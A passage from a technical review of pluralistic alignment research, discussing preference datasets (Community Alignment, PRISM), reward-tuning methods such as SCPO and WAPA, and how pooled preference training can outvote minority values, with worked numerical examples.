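In both experiments, all the labels in a training set reflected the same preference. The judge that favored traditional answers did so on every prompt, whether the user asked about religion or gardening, and never chose an answer for being clearer or more useful. A single annotator who consistently applied one fixed preference would produce the same kind of labels.

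A real population would give a much weaker signal. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have one traditional and one secular answer. If every label favors the traditional answer, it wins all 1,000 comparisons. If 60% of people prefer it, it wins 600 and loses 400, so the net push toward traditional answers at the start of DPO is a fifth as strong. People who choose partly for clarity or tone would weaken the push further. The win rates of 0.8 and above are therefore close to a best case, and tests with real people may well show smaller gains from the same candidates.

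## Learning from a small sample of the population itself

To learn what a population wants, a developer eventually has to replace the judge model with people. Zhang and colleagues did this for their Community Alignment data set. They didn't train a model on it, and they say later work with the data will be the most meaningful test of NC sampling.

### How Community Alignment records people's choices

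A data-labeling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. They worked in two waves, in the spring and autumn of 2025. Each conversation had two to four turns, and at each turn the person picked one of four answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the first turn, three answers came from NC sampling and the fourth was the model's default. In later turns, all four came from NC sampling. People were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

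People started with prepared prompts and then wrote their own. Llama generated 1,146 prepared prompts in English, and professionals translated them into the other languages. Many people judged the same prepared prompts, so 2,582 prompts (apparently counting translations separately) have at least ten annotators each.

Ten people choosing from the same four answers can reveal a disagreement that one person can't. If 30% of a population would pick the religious answer, the chance that none of the ten picks it is about 3%. If only 10% would, the chance rises to 35%. Ten people are therefore enough to detect a sizable minority but not to measure its size precisely, since the standard error on a 30% share is about 14 points.

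The prepared prompts also avoid many topics on which values differ. The researchers told Llama not to write about politics, human rights, physical health, or mental or emotional health, so a prompt like "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably have been excluded. When participants wrote their own prompts, the instructions encouraged them to discuss something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. But usually only one person judged each of those prompts, so the prompts that many people judged are mostly about milder topics.

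Annotators explained 44% of their choices. One person preferred answer D for its measured advice and its acknowledgment that children develop at their own pace. Without the explanation, a developer would know only that the person preferred D.

To keep out careless choices, the researchers had everyone first complete ten training tasks. About one in eleven of the training tasks was an attention test in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed such checks.

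Annotators might also reward answers simply for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign of this in 9,432 English pairs from the data set. The chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 15.7% and equally agreeable in the rest. Training on these choices should therefore do little to encourage flattery.

### How it differs from PRISM

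PRISM also contains real people's judgments, which the steering experiments did not use.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 in 75 countries | 3,603 in 5 countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People in demographically balanced subsets | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |
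| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Candidates in the first turn | independent answers from 21 models | three NC answers and one default |

The table follows Zhang and colleagues, who apparently count each choice from a set as one comparison. If each choice is instead counted as three pairs, Community Alignment contains about 700,000 pairs.

PRISM has two advantages. It covers many more countries, although thinly, and its participants scored each answer on a scale up to 100, which shows how much they liked it rather than just which one they chose.

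A new person's choices in PRISM are hard to predict. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on some participants and tested them on others. Most of the models could use the new participants' earlier choices. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right on 57% of pairs and the best personalized model on 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy may be low because the candidates are too similar, because people's choices are noisy, or because a few earlier choices are weak evidence of the next one. A comparable test on Community Alignment would help separate these explanations, because its candidates vary more.

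### Who the sample missed

The instructions were in English in every country, and the labeling company screened people for some English proficiency. The researchers asked for explanations in English so that auditors could check them. Someone who spoke only Hindi therefore could not take part, even though the Hindi conversations were meant to represent Hindi speakers. The audits may have narrowed the sample further, because people with weak English will find it harder to write explanations that auditors rate highly.

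People over 55 had serious trouble with the annotation software and needed live help by video call. Many finished late or not at all. They made up 12% of the annotators in the United States and 4% in India, where 74% of the annotators were under 35. The Indian sample was also 69% male, although the researchers had aimed for an even split.

The researchers used the second wave to recruit more people from groups the first had missed. They then selected a subset in each country balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. India's subset has 775 of the original 1,192 people and is 54% male. Every group is within five percentage points of its target except people over 55 in France and Italy, who are within ten. But the age and gender targets describe users of generative AI rather than all adults, so two thirds of India's subset is still under 35.

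Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and Zhang and colleagues gave up trying. In France, 50% of all annotators had at least some graduate education, compared with 48% in the balanced subset. They therefore warn against treating the subsets as fully representative.

### Balanced demographics and unbalanced values

Annotators who perfectly match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and education may still differ from it in values. Suppose half the people in every demographic group hold traditional values, but those people are half as likely as the others to sign up for online annotation work. One third of the annotators in each group will then hold traditional values. Changing the mix of groups can't correct this, because the share is the same in all of them.

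The researchers recorded political leaning but did not balance on it, so their figures show how balancing the demographics affected it. Among all the American annotators, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. In the balanced subset, the figures were 34% and 14%, so the political imbalance became slightly worse. In Italy, balancing reduced the ratio of left to right from about three to one to a little over two to one. About a quarter of the Americans and half of the Italians did not state a leaning, so the true ratios could differ.

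Political leaning is a rough guide to whether someone wants a religious condolence, and the demographic tables don't include religion. A developer interested in traditional values could ask potential annotators a few questions from the World Values Survey and recruit based on their answers. This would not reach people who never see the invitation, but it would show whether the sample includes enough people who hold those values.

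### How SCPO separates a country's preferences from general ones

Most populations will supply far fewer comparisons than Community Alignment has, and many of those will reflect tastes that people everywhere share, such as wanting an answer that addresses the question. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) introduces SCPO, a method meant to focus training on the comparisons that reflect less widely shared tastes. SCPO takes a global reward model that other researchers have trained on broad preference data and tunes it on one country's choices from PRISM.

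Let d be the global model's score for the answer a person chose minus its score for the answer they rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the global model gives to the person's choice is

p = σ(d).

SCPO first applies a filter, which keeps a pair only if p < τ. With τ at 0.5, the filter keeps the pairs that the global model ranks the other way. It then weights each remaining pair by

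W = min(exp(d/β), 1)

and multiplies the pair's term in the usual reward-model loss by W. This β controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows, and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

One Canadian participant asked whether Nietzsche was wrong. They rated an answer that declined to judge philosophical beliefs 92 and one that began by describing the debate about his work 52. The global model scored these answers −0.89 and 0.51, so d is −1.40 and p is about 0.20. The pair passes the filter at τ = 0.5. With β = 1, its weight is exp(−1.40), or about a quarter of full weight.

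We can work out what the weighting does at the start of training, when the model being tuned is still identical to the global model. In ordinary training, the push from each pair is proportional to 1 − p, so the model learns most from the choices it predicted worst. With β at 1, SCPO's weight on a disagreement is p/(1 − p), and the push becomes

(1 − p) · p/(1 − p) = p.

When the global model gave a choice a probability of 5%, that choice has a push of 0.95 in ordinary training and 0.05 in SCPO. A near tie has a push of about 0.5 in both. SCPO filters out the pairs the global model already predicts well and learns little from those it predicts worst, so most of the initial learning comes from pairs whose two options the global model scores almost equally.

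### What SCPO gained

Oh and colleagues trained on the choices of PRISM participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They held out 15% of the participants in each country for testing and measured how often each reward model ranked a pair as the participant had. They also reported accuracy on the pairs that the global model ranked wrongly, on which that model's accuracy is zero by definition.

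The table gives averages over the seven countries for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The last column contains approximate values calculated from the other two.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs the global model ranked wrongly | Pairs it ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 58.55 | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 | 87 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 35 |
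| Weights only | 61.13 | 18.21 | 92 |
| SCPO, initial settings | 62.72 | 40.57 | 78 |
| SCPO, tuned settings | 63.42 | 28.69 | 88 |

Tuned SCPO beat ordinary tuning by only 1.30 points, and there are reasons to doubt that this gain would hold up on new data. Oh and colleagues chose the tuned settings, τ = 0.7 and β = 1.1, because they gave the highest averages on test comparisons, and they describe no separate validation set. This makes the result look better than it would on new people. With the initial settings, SCPO averaged 62.72, a gain of 0.60 points. A separate run in the search over τ, apparently with the same initial settings, averaged 60.98, which is worse than ordinary tuning.

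The test sets are also small. Judging from the published percentages, Mexico had only 122 test pairs and all seven countries together had about 2,265. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico, where SCPO with the initial settings ranked about eight more pairs correctly than ordinary tuning. Across all seven countries, tuned SCPO ranked about 23 more pairs correctly. Many of these pairs come from the same few people, so the results are even less certain than these counts suggest.

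The filter does seem to select useful pairs. Average accuracy was 63.73% with the filter, and 60.26% when Oh and colleagues instead kept a random subset of the same size and weighted it the same way. The 63.73% again comes from the best threshold in the search, but the gap is larger than most of the others in the study.

Tuning did little to improve the accuracy of Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model. The untuned model was right 62.55% of the time, ordinary tuning raised this to 62.86%, and SCPO's best version, which used only the weights, reached 63.01%, 0.15 points above ordinary tuning. Adding the filter lowered accuracy below the untuned model's, even with the tuned settings.

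A further test used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of each country's respondents who chose each option. Oh and colleagues compared these shares with the reward models' scores for the options. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, SCPO averaged 89.68 and the global model 82.99. This is a much bigger improvement, and the survey answers did not come from PRISM. But the test covered only the four countries where SCPO had done best, and SCPO scored slightly below the global model in one of them, Australia. The published results also don't include a model trained with ordinary tuning, so any training on the country's choices might have produced the gain.

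All these tests concern reward models. Oh and colleagues did not use the reward models to train a language model, so the study doesn't show whether anyone in Chile or Israel would have received better answers.

### Does down-weighting disagreement remove noise or values?

Tuned SCPO still misranked 71% of the pairs in the third column of the table. If those pairs reflect what makes a country's preferences distinctive, the method missed most of it. With its initial settings, SCPO ranked 40.57% of them correctly and was still slightly ahead of ordinary tuning overall. Tuning the settings for overall accuracy raised it by 0.7 points but lowered accuracy by 12 points on the pairs where the country differed. A developer who wants to serve an under-represented population might well prefer the initial settings.

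Oh and colleagues don't think a higher score on the disputed pairs is necessarily better. They argue that strong disagreement with the global model is more likely to be an annotation error, while weak disagreement may reflect a subtle cultural difference. They also worry that training on the most extreme choices would bias a model. The filter-only model's results support part of this concern. It got 63% of the disputed pairs right but only about 35% of the others, so it had mostly learned to reverse the global model's rankings.

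The argument about errors depends on how many people really want the answer that the global model scores low. Suppose annotators make the wrong choice 5% of the time. If 1% of people want the low-scored answer, only 16% of the recorded choices for it are genuine, but if 40% want it, 93% are. The global model may be equally confident in both cases, so a developer can't tell which case applies from the size of the disagreement. A reward model trained mostly on people who want secular condolences might confidently score a religious one low, and SCPO would then learn least from the choices that could correct it.

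The examples Oh and colleagues print include both kinds of disagreement. In one extreme case, an answer about slices of cheesecake breaks off into computer code, which is surely noise. In another, a user asks why the model dislikes New Zealand's National party, and the model calls it a party for white middle-aged people. The researchers class this as an unwarranted opinion, but it may have been the opinion the participant wanted to hear.

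In other cases, the global model seems to be wrong. A Canadian participant who feared they were too old to learn Japanese gave a score of 31 to an answer about the language and 11 to one that began as if the writer were a 58-year-old who also wanted to learn Japanese. The global model scored the second answer 6.25 points higher. The participant's choice is sensible and has nothing obvious to do with Canada, yet SCPO with β = 1 gives it a weight of 0.002.

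Some weak disagreements are no more reliable. A Chilean participant gave scores of 94 and 93 to two answers about cheating in exams, and SCPO gave that pair a weight of 0.5. It gave only half as much weight to the Canadian's 40-point preference about Nietzsche. SCPO's weights depend only on the global model's scores, so they don't reflect how strongly people felt, which PRISM records.

Oh and colleagues note that the pairs SCPO emphasizes often differ in tone, style or depth, and take this as a sign that SCPO finds culturally specific ways of communicating. But PRISM's candidates came from ordinary sampling and seldom differed in values, so a simpler explanation may be that people had mostly style and quality to choose between.

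Asking several people about the same pair is a better way to identify errors. If annotators make mistakes 5% of the time, there is about a one in a thousand chance that four or more of ten people pick an answer none of them wants. This check is possible with Community Alignment, which repeats prompts, but not with PRISM.

### Spending a limited budget

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of choices has to decide how many people to ask and how many choices each should make. Choices by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information about a population than choices by different people. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent choices by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of choices per person and c is the correlation between choices by the same person. If c is 0.1, 1,340 choices are equivalent to about 176 independent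 ones when 20 people make 67 each, and to about 705 when 134 people make ten each. Longer sessions are still useful for learning about individuals, and they save the cost of recruiting and training more people.

The choice of prompts also matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes CARE, a multilingual set of human preferences on 3,490 culture-specific questions from sources such as regional social media. People are more likely to disagree about such questions than about a packing list, although some may test knowledge of a culture more than its values.

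Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to choose which comparisons to put to people when a language model guesses the rest from a description of each person. Let a be the model's estimate of the probability that someone prefers the first answer to the second, and let b be the average estimate of three other models. If b is right, the expected squared error of the first model's guess is

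s = b(1 − a)² + (1 − b)a².

Suppose the first model is 90% sure that a mourner wants the secular condolence. If the other models' average is also 90%, s is 0.09. If their average is 40%, s rises to 0.49, and asking the mourner becomes much more useful. If the first model's guess is 50%, s is 0.25 whatever the others' average. The method therefore favors cases where the first model is confident and the others contradict it over cases where the first model is unsure. A confident contradiction is a reason to ask a person here, rather than a reason to trust the label less, as in SCPO.

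The method, called welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), also takes into account who would benefit. It repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest gain, which is approximately

(s/M) · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1).

Here M is the number of comparisons for the person, w is the priority the developer gives them, and U measures how accurate their labels are, with a maximum of 1. The constant ε was 0.5 in the experiments. When ρ is 1, the last factor is 1 for everyone. When ρ is lower, people with less accurate labels get more weight. With ρ at −5, the same improvement counts about 26% more for someone whose U is 0.77 than for someone whose U is 0.82.

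Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on collections of invented personas with synthetic preferences, grouped by region. They revealed the true labels for 20% of the comparisons and used the model's guesses for the rest. For the African personas, with equal priorities, average label accuracy on the scale of U rose from 81.87% to 90.38%, compared with 85.53% when the questions were chosen at random. For the worst-served tenth of personas, accuracy rose from 77.05% to 87.53%.

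Prioritizing one group can lower accuracy for others. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of a target group of about 10% of the personas raised its label accuracy by 9 to 10 points, but the group received more than a third of the budget. Accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-served personas. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered part of that loss but reduced the target group's gain.

The researchers then trained models with DPO on the mixed labels. WAPA achieved 75 to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought over training entirely on guesses. The best competing method achieved 50 to 59%, although the absolute difference between the two methods was only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Changing the priorities made even less difference after training. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues tried four settings, no measure for the personas used in training varied by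 more than 0.13 points, so a developer can direct the budget toward a group and still end up with nearly the same model.

This may be partly because the target group was a random tenth of the personas, with no particular values in common. Members of a real religious community would share some values, so their labels might reinforce each other in training. Thirteen human raters also ranked the models' answers and placed WAPA's above those from random questions, but they judged whether the answers suited the invented personas, not whether they would want such answers themselves.

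A bigger risk for under-represented populations is that WAPA looks for errors by comparing models, and the models may share an error. If every model assigns a 95% probability to a mourner wanting a secular reply, s is only 0.05, and WAPA is unlikely to select that question. If the mourner wants a religious reply, the squared error is 0.90. Developers could guard against this by choosing part of the sample at random, because a random question can expose a mistake that every model makes.

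## When the population is a minority among the annotators

Pooled training fits one reward or one model to all annotators' comparisons. If most annotators want something different from what the target population wants, the trained model can serve that population worse than before, even if its members chose among diverse candidates. The steering experiments avoided this problem because every label in a training set favored the same value.

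### How pooling outvotes a minority

Let answer A be a secular condolence and answer B a religious one. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, 10% prefer B, and everyone picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time. A then wins

0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82

of all comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this by scoring A ln(0.82/0.18), or 1.52 points, above B. If the original model gives A and B equally often, the best KL-penalized model gives B in 18% of its answers when β is 1, in 4.6% when β is 0.5, and about once in four million when β is 0.1.

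These two candidates differ sharply on the value in question, so a lack of diversity is not the cause. Diversity can even reduce the share of religious condolences. If the original model gives B only 4% of the time, training on comparisons among secular condolences would leave that share roughly unchanged. Training on comparisons between A and B, where most annotators prefer A, would lower it to 0.9% with β at 1.

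Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers also reduce several people's judgments to a majority vote before training. With nine annotators per prompt in this example, A wins the vote 98.8% of the time. If the model initially gives A and B equally often and β is 1, training on these votes leaves B with 1.2% of the answers, compared with 18% without the vote.

Pooled comparisons also don't reflect how much each side cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see content other than the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and greatly harms those who need the money. Suppose leaving the grant out gains one point for each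 of the 80% who don't need it and loses 20 points for each of the others. The comparisons would favor leaving it out by four to one, even though the average user loses 3.2 points.

With only one choice from each person, we can't detect such differences, or even distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Halpern and colleagues explain that two choices per person can distinguish them. If half the people pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick B 90% of the time, a person's two choices match 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. Community Alignment has many choices from each person, but pooled training discards this information.

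### How the mix of candidates can change the winner

With more than two answers, the result of pooling also depends on which other candidates people saw. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the other candidates.

The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

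Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z),

where both sums run over the candidates z, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of choices that y wins against z. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate has a higher score. This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model has to score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which such a model ranks an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

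Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. A vague condolence that nobody minds can therefore rank above both a religious one and a firmly secular one.

It can also fail to favor an answer that beats every other one head to head. Suppose 60% of people rank A first, B second and B′ last, where B′ is a slightly clumsier version of B. The other 40% rank B first, B′ second and A last. A wins 60% of the time against each of the others, so its average is 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against B′, so its average is 0.7. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, training gives a model that chooses A 98% of the time when the candidates are only A and B, but B 95% of the time when B′ is added.

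The near-copy, B′, helps the smaller group here only because everybody notices that it is clumsier than B. B overtakes A if more than 80% of people pick B over B′. If people found B and B′ equally good, B's average would be 0.45 and A would stay ahead.

Copies of equal quality can still change the result when there are three kinds of answer. Suppose a religious condolence wins 60% of the time against an offer of practical help and 55% against a secular condolence, and the practical offer wins 65% of the time against the secular one. The religious condolence has the highest average win rate, 0.575, and the practical offer has 0.525. Now add two more secular condolences that people like exactly as much as the first. The practical offer moves into first place because its average rises to 0.588 while the religious condolence's falls to 0.563, even though people's preferences are the same and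 the religious condolence still beats every other answer head to head.

Temperature sampling tends to produce many similar secular answers. NC sampling should produce fewer near-duplicates, but it also determines the mix of answers, so a developer who chooses a sampling method is partly choosing whose preference prevails.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies and propose a correction. They give each candidate a weight w, the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other candidate, and minimize

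−Σ w(y) · w(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

plus a term that keeps the scores small. Two near-copies then roughly share the weight that one of them would have alone.

To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-copies, the topic with the highest average score under the standard method changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's scores barely changed. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

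The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. An embedding may place a religious and a secular condolence close together because both are about grief. The method would then treat them as near-copies and give less weight to the difference that matters most. A badly written answer may also get a large weight because nothing else resembles it.

The weights would not necessarily put A first in the 60/40 example either. If A has half the total weight and B and B′ have a quarter each, B still comes first when more than 90% of people prefer it to B′. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that people rate near-copies almost equally.

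Because other candidates affect the result, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. The 60% who want A could claim to prefer B′ to B. B's average would then fall to 0.4 and B′ would rise only to 0.5, so A would win again.

### What a single model can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction a training method can lose because it learns only from comparisons. Let u(y) be a person's satisfaction with answer y, from 0 to 1, and suppose they choose y over y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))). A large η means that choices follow satisfaction closely. Distortion is the average satisfaction that the best single distribution of answers would give, divided by the average under the trained model, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion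 below

(η/2) · (e^η + 1) / (e^η − 1).

If people pick a perfect answer over a useless one 90% of the time, η is 2.2 and the bound is 1.37. Even the best method can then guarantee no more than 73% of the achievable satisfaction.

Fitting a pooled reward does worse. For large η, its distortion can be at least about η, which is twice the optimum. Gölz and colleagues also found that this distortion has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not independent draws from one distribution. NC candidates are not independent draws, so guarantees that assume independence may not apply to them. But these results describe the worst case over all possible preferences, and they don't show that NC candidates cause such losses in practice.

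Nash learning from human feedback reaches the optimal bound. It doesn't assign scores to answers, and instead looks for the model π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. Without a KL penalty, this method gives A every time in both the 90/10 and the 60/40 example, since A beats each alternative head to head. B′ can no longer change the result, but the people who prefer B never get it. A guarantee about average satisfaction allows this.

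### Training for each group or for the worst-served one

Several remedies are meant to protect the minority directly. The table shows how often people get the answer they prefer under each remedy in the 90/10 example. The starting model gives B 4% of the time, and the KL penalty is assumed to be too weak to matter.

| Method | Majority gets A | Minority gets B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 100% | 0% | 90% |
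| Separate model for each group | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Max-min training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group robust preference optimization | 96% | 4% | 87% |
| Sampling from a 90/10 mixture | 90% | 10% | 82% |

Separate training fits a reward r_g to the comparisons of each group g and maximizes

average r_g − β · KL(π_g ‖ π₀)

for that group's own model π_g. It has the best result in the table because it has the most information. The developer must know each annotator's group during training and each user's group afterwards, and must collect enough comparisons from every group. People who differ from the rest of their group lose out, as do people who belong to none of the groups the developer thought of.

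Groups also overlap. Someone can be Brazilian, religious and over 55, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by training one model that receives all of a user's memberships as input. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), aims to ensure that for every group g and every fixed distribution of answers q,

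average over g of [P(q ≻ π) − P(π ≻ q)] ≤ ε_g.

No fixed alternative can then beat the model by much within any group. The error ε_g shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. A group that makes up 1% of annotators therefore needs a total sample ten times as large as a group that makes up 10% to get the same guarantee.

GLHF also depends on how well group membership predicts what people want. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer, GLHF can come close to the best possible result for them. If membership doesn't predict preferences at all, GLHF's worst case is no better than that of a single model for everyone.

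Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With GLHF, average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of its achievable satisfaction instead of 78%. They also tested GLHF on a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. Both tests involved choosing among a few fixed options, which is much simpler than training a chatbot to write new answers.

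When a developer has to give everyone the same model, max-min training looks after the group that the model serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, maximize

min over g of (average r_g) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

They motivate this with an impossibility result. Pooled training learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their size. If s is a group's share of the annotators, the parameters of the pooled reward differ from those of the group's own reward by at least

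ε(1 − s) / (4D),

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D is a limit on the size of the features the reward uses. For the same ε and D, this minimum is nine times as large for a 10% group as for a 90% group.

Their experiments, with models that are now old, showed the same pattern. They trained a single reward model on two groups of GPT-4-simulated annotators with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. When the groups were equal, the model predicted the choices of the group that later became the minority with 70.4% accuracy. This fell to 48.8% when the majority was twice as large and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. Most of the minority's drop had occurred by a ratio of two to one, when accuracy was already below the 50% expected from guessing.

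Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B and compared its answers with the original model's. On three pairs of groups, training on a pooled reward with a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one gave the minority win rates of 45% to 46%, while max-min training gave 56% to 60%. The majority also did slightly better under max-min training. With only 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the evidence is mainly that all three pairs agree.

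The majority doesn't have to lose when one answer can please both groups. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooled training produced long positive reviews, and max-min training produced short positive ones. But a condolence can't be both openly religious and strictly secular, so the majority in the 90/10 example loses a lot. The result would be the same 50% even if the minority were one person in a thousand.

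Max-min training also depends on where each group's scores are set to zero, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero and the choice affects which group appears worst off. In the 90/10 example, each group's scores for A and B are 2.2 points apart. If both groups score the answer they dislike at 0, max-min training gives B half the time. If both of the minority's scores are then raised by one point, B's share falls to 27%, even though the comparisons are the same. Developers therefore need to set every group's zero by the same rule, such as using the group's average score for the original model's answers.

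Group robust preference optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), works with training losses instead of rewards. In Brodkey and colleagues' account, it minimizes the largest loss of any group:

min over π of max over g of L_g(π),

where L_g is the preference-training loss, such as the DPO loss, on group g's comparisons. In the 90/10 example, any step toward A raises the minority's loss and any step toward B raises the majority's. The best compromise is not to move, so B stays at 4%. Compared with pooled training, the minority is protected from getting even less, but it doesn't get a model that reflects its values. A group whose choices are mostly random can also dominate training, because its loss stays high whatever the model does.

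Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to help smaller groups without group labels. They trained models with DPO on PRISM and Community Alignment and found that education groups with few annotators tended to have lower preference margins, meaning that the model favored those people's chosen answers less strongly over the rejected ones. MixDPO assumes that the strength of preference, b, varies between comparisons and minimizes the average of

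−log E[σ(b · Δ)].

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and E is the average over a learned distribution of b. On PRISM, the method improved the margins averaged equally over groups. However, b is always positive, so the method can represent people who hold the same preference more or less strongly, but not people with the opposite preference. If fitted to the 90/10 data, it would still favor A.

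### Mixtures and personal reward models

A mixture can represent opposite preferences without labels. It assumes that several reward functions produced the pooled choices:

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ v_k · σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y′)),

where v_k is the share of people with reward r_k. Chakraborty and colleagues fit one by assigning each person to the reward that best explains their choices, refitting each reward to the people assigned to it, and repeating. In their simulation, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. However, the simulated users fell into two groups with clearly different preferences, and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two. Real annotators may vary by degrees, and the method needs several choices from each person.

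The developer must then decide how to use the rewards. Halpern and colleagues mention showing several answers, combining them into a consensus, choosing the reward that suits the user, or picking one at random. Picking at random in proportion to group size keeps B at 10% of answers, no matter how weak the KL penalty is. But the pick doesn't depend on who is asking, so on average this satisfies fewer people than always giving A.

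Personal reward models go further and fit each user separately. A common version gives person i the reward

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_ik · r_k(x, y),

with components r_k that everyone shares and weights w_ik that the system estimates from a few of the person's choices.

Varied candidates can help a minority. In the 90/10 example, a new user has a 10% chance of preferring B. If they pick B over A once, that chance rises to 50%, and a second pick raises it to 90%. If the score gap between the candidates were a tenth as large, reaching 90% would take 20 consecutive picks of the more religious answer.

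This method works worst for new users, because the system treats them as average until it has seen enough of their choices, and the average mostly reflects the majority. It also works poorly for people whose values none of the components express. For example, if every component ignores religion, no set of weights can produce a preference for religious answers. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

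Competition between companies could also lead to personal models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study a theoretical market in which companies pursue their own interests and each user picks the most useful system. If companies can tailor their systems to each user, and the companies' interests are varied enough that some combination of them approximates each user's interests, every user does nearly as well as with a fully aligned system that knows only what all the companies know. If each company must offer everyone the same system, users can end up with systems that reveal nothing useful, because a company may withhold information from everyone if it dislikes what some users would do with it. On this account, a minority can't rely on competition alone if every company offers a single default.

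### Knowing whose values apply

Separate models and personal rewards work only if the system knows what the current user wants. If the system has to guess, and guesses correctly equally often for both groups in the 90/10 example, it must be right more than 90% of the time to satisfy more people than a model that always gives A. A less accurate system would still help the minority, but it would satisfy fewer people in the majority than always giving A.

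In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models make such guesses, using 2,499 cases from 500 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. In each case, a model saw a user's earlier comments and a new discussion, and predicted which of about six stances the user would take. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 defined the stances and labeled what the users had actually written.

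With one direct prediction, Gemini 3.7 Flash identified a person's stance correctly 27.5% of the time. When the researchers instead used verbalized sampling with four candidates, accuracy fell to 25.5%. The candidates included the person's actual stance in 73.2% of cases, but the model picked it in only 34.8% of those. When the actual stance was included, a random pick would have been right about 25% of the time, since the four candidates usually took different stances.

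Asking the model for repeated answers and choosing the most consistent one had the opposite weakness. The person's stance appeared among the candidates in only 33.8% of cases, but the model picked it in 81% of those, for an overall accuracy of 27.3%. Generating varied answers and choosing the one that suits a person are therefore separate abilities, and including the person's stance among the candidates more often did not by itself improve the predictions.

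Training on people's comments didn't solve the problem either. SFT on comments and stance labels made Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, better at imitating the comments but lowered its accuracy at predicting stances from 27.8% to 19.5%. GRPO raised accuracy on validation cases from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first half of training, but only to 25.4% by the end. In most groups of eight answers, all were wrong or all were right, so the advantages were zero.

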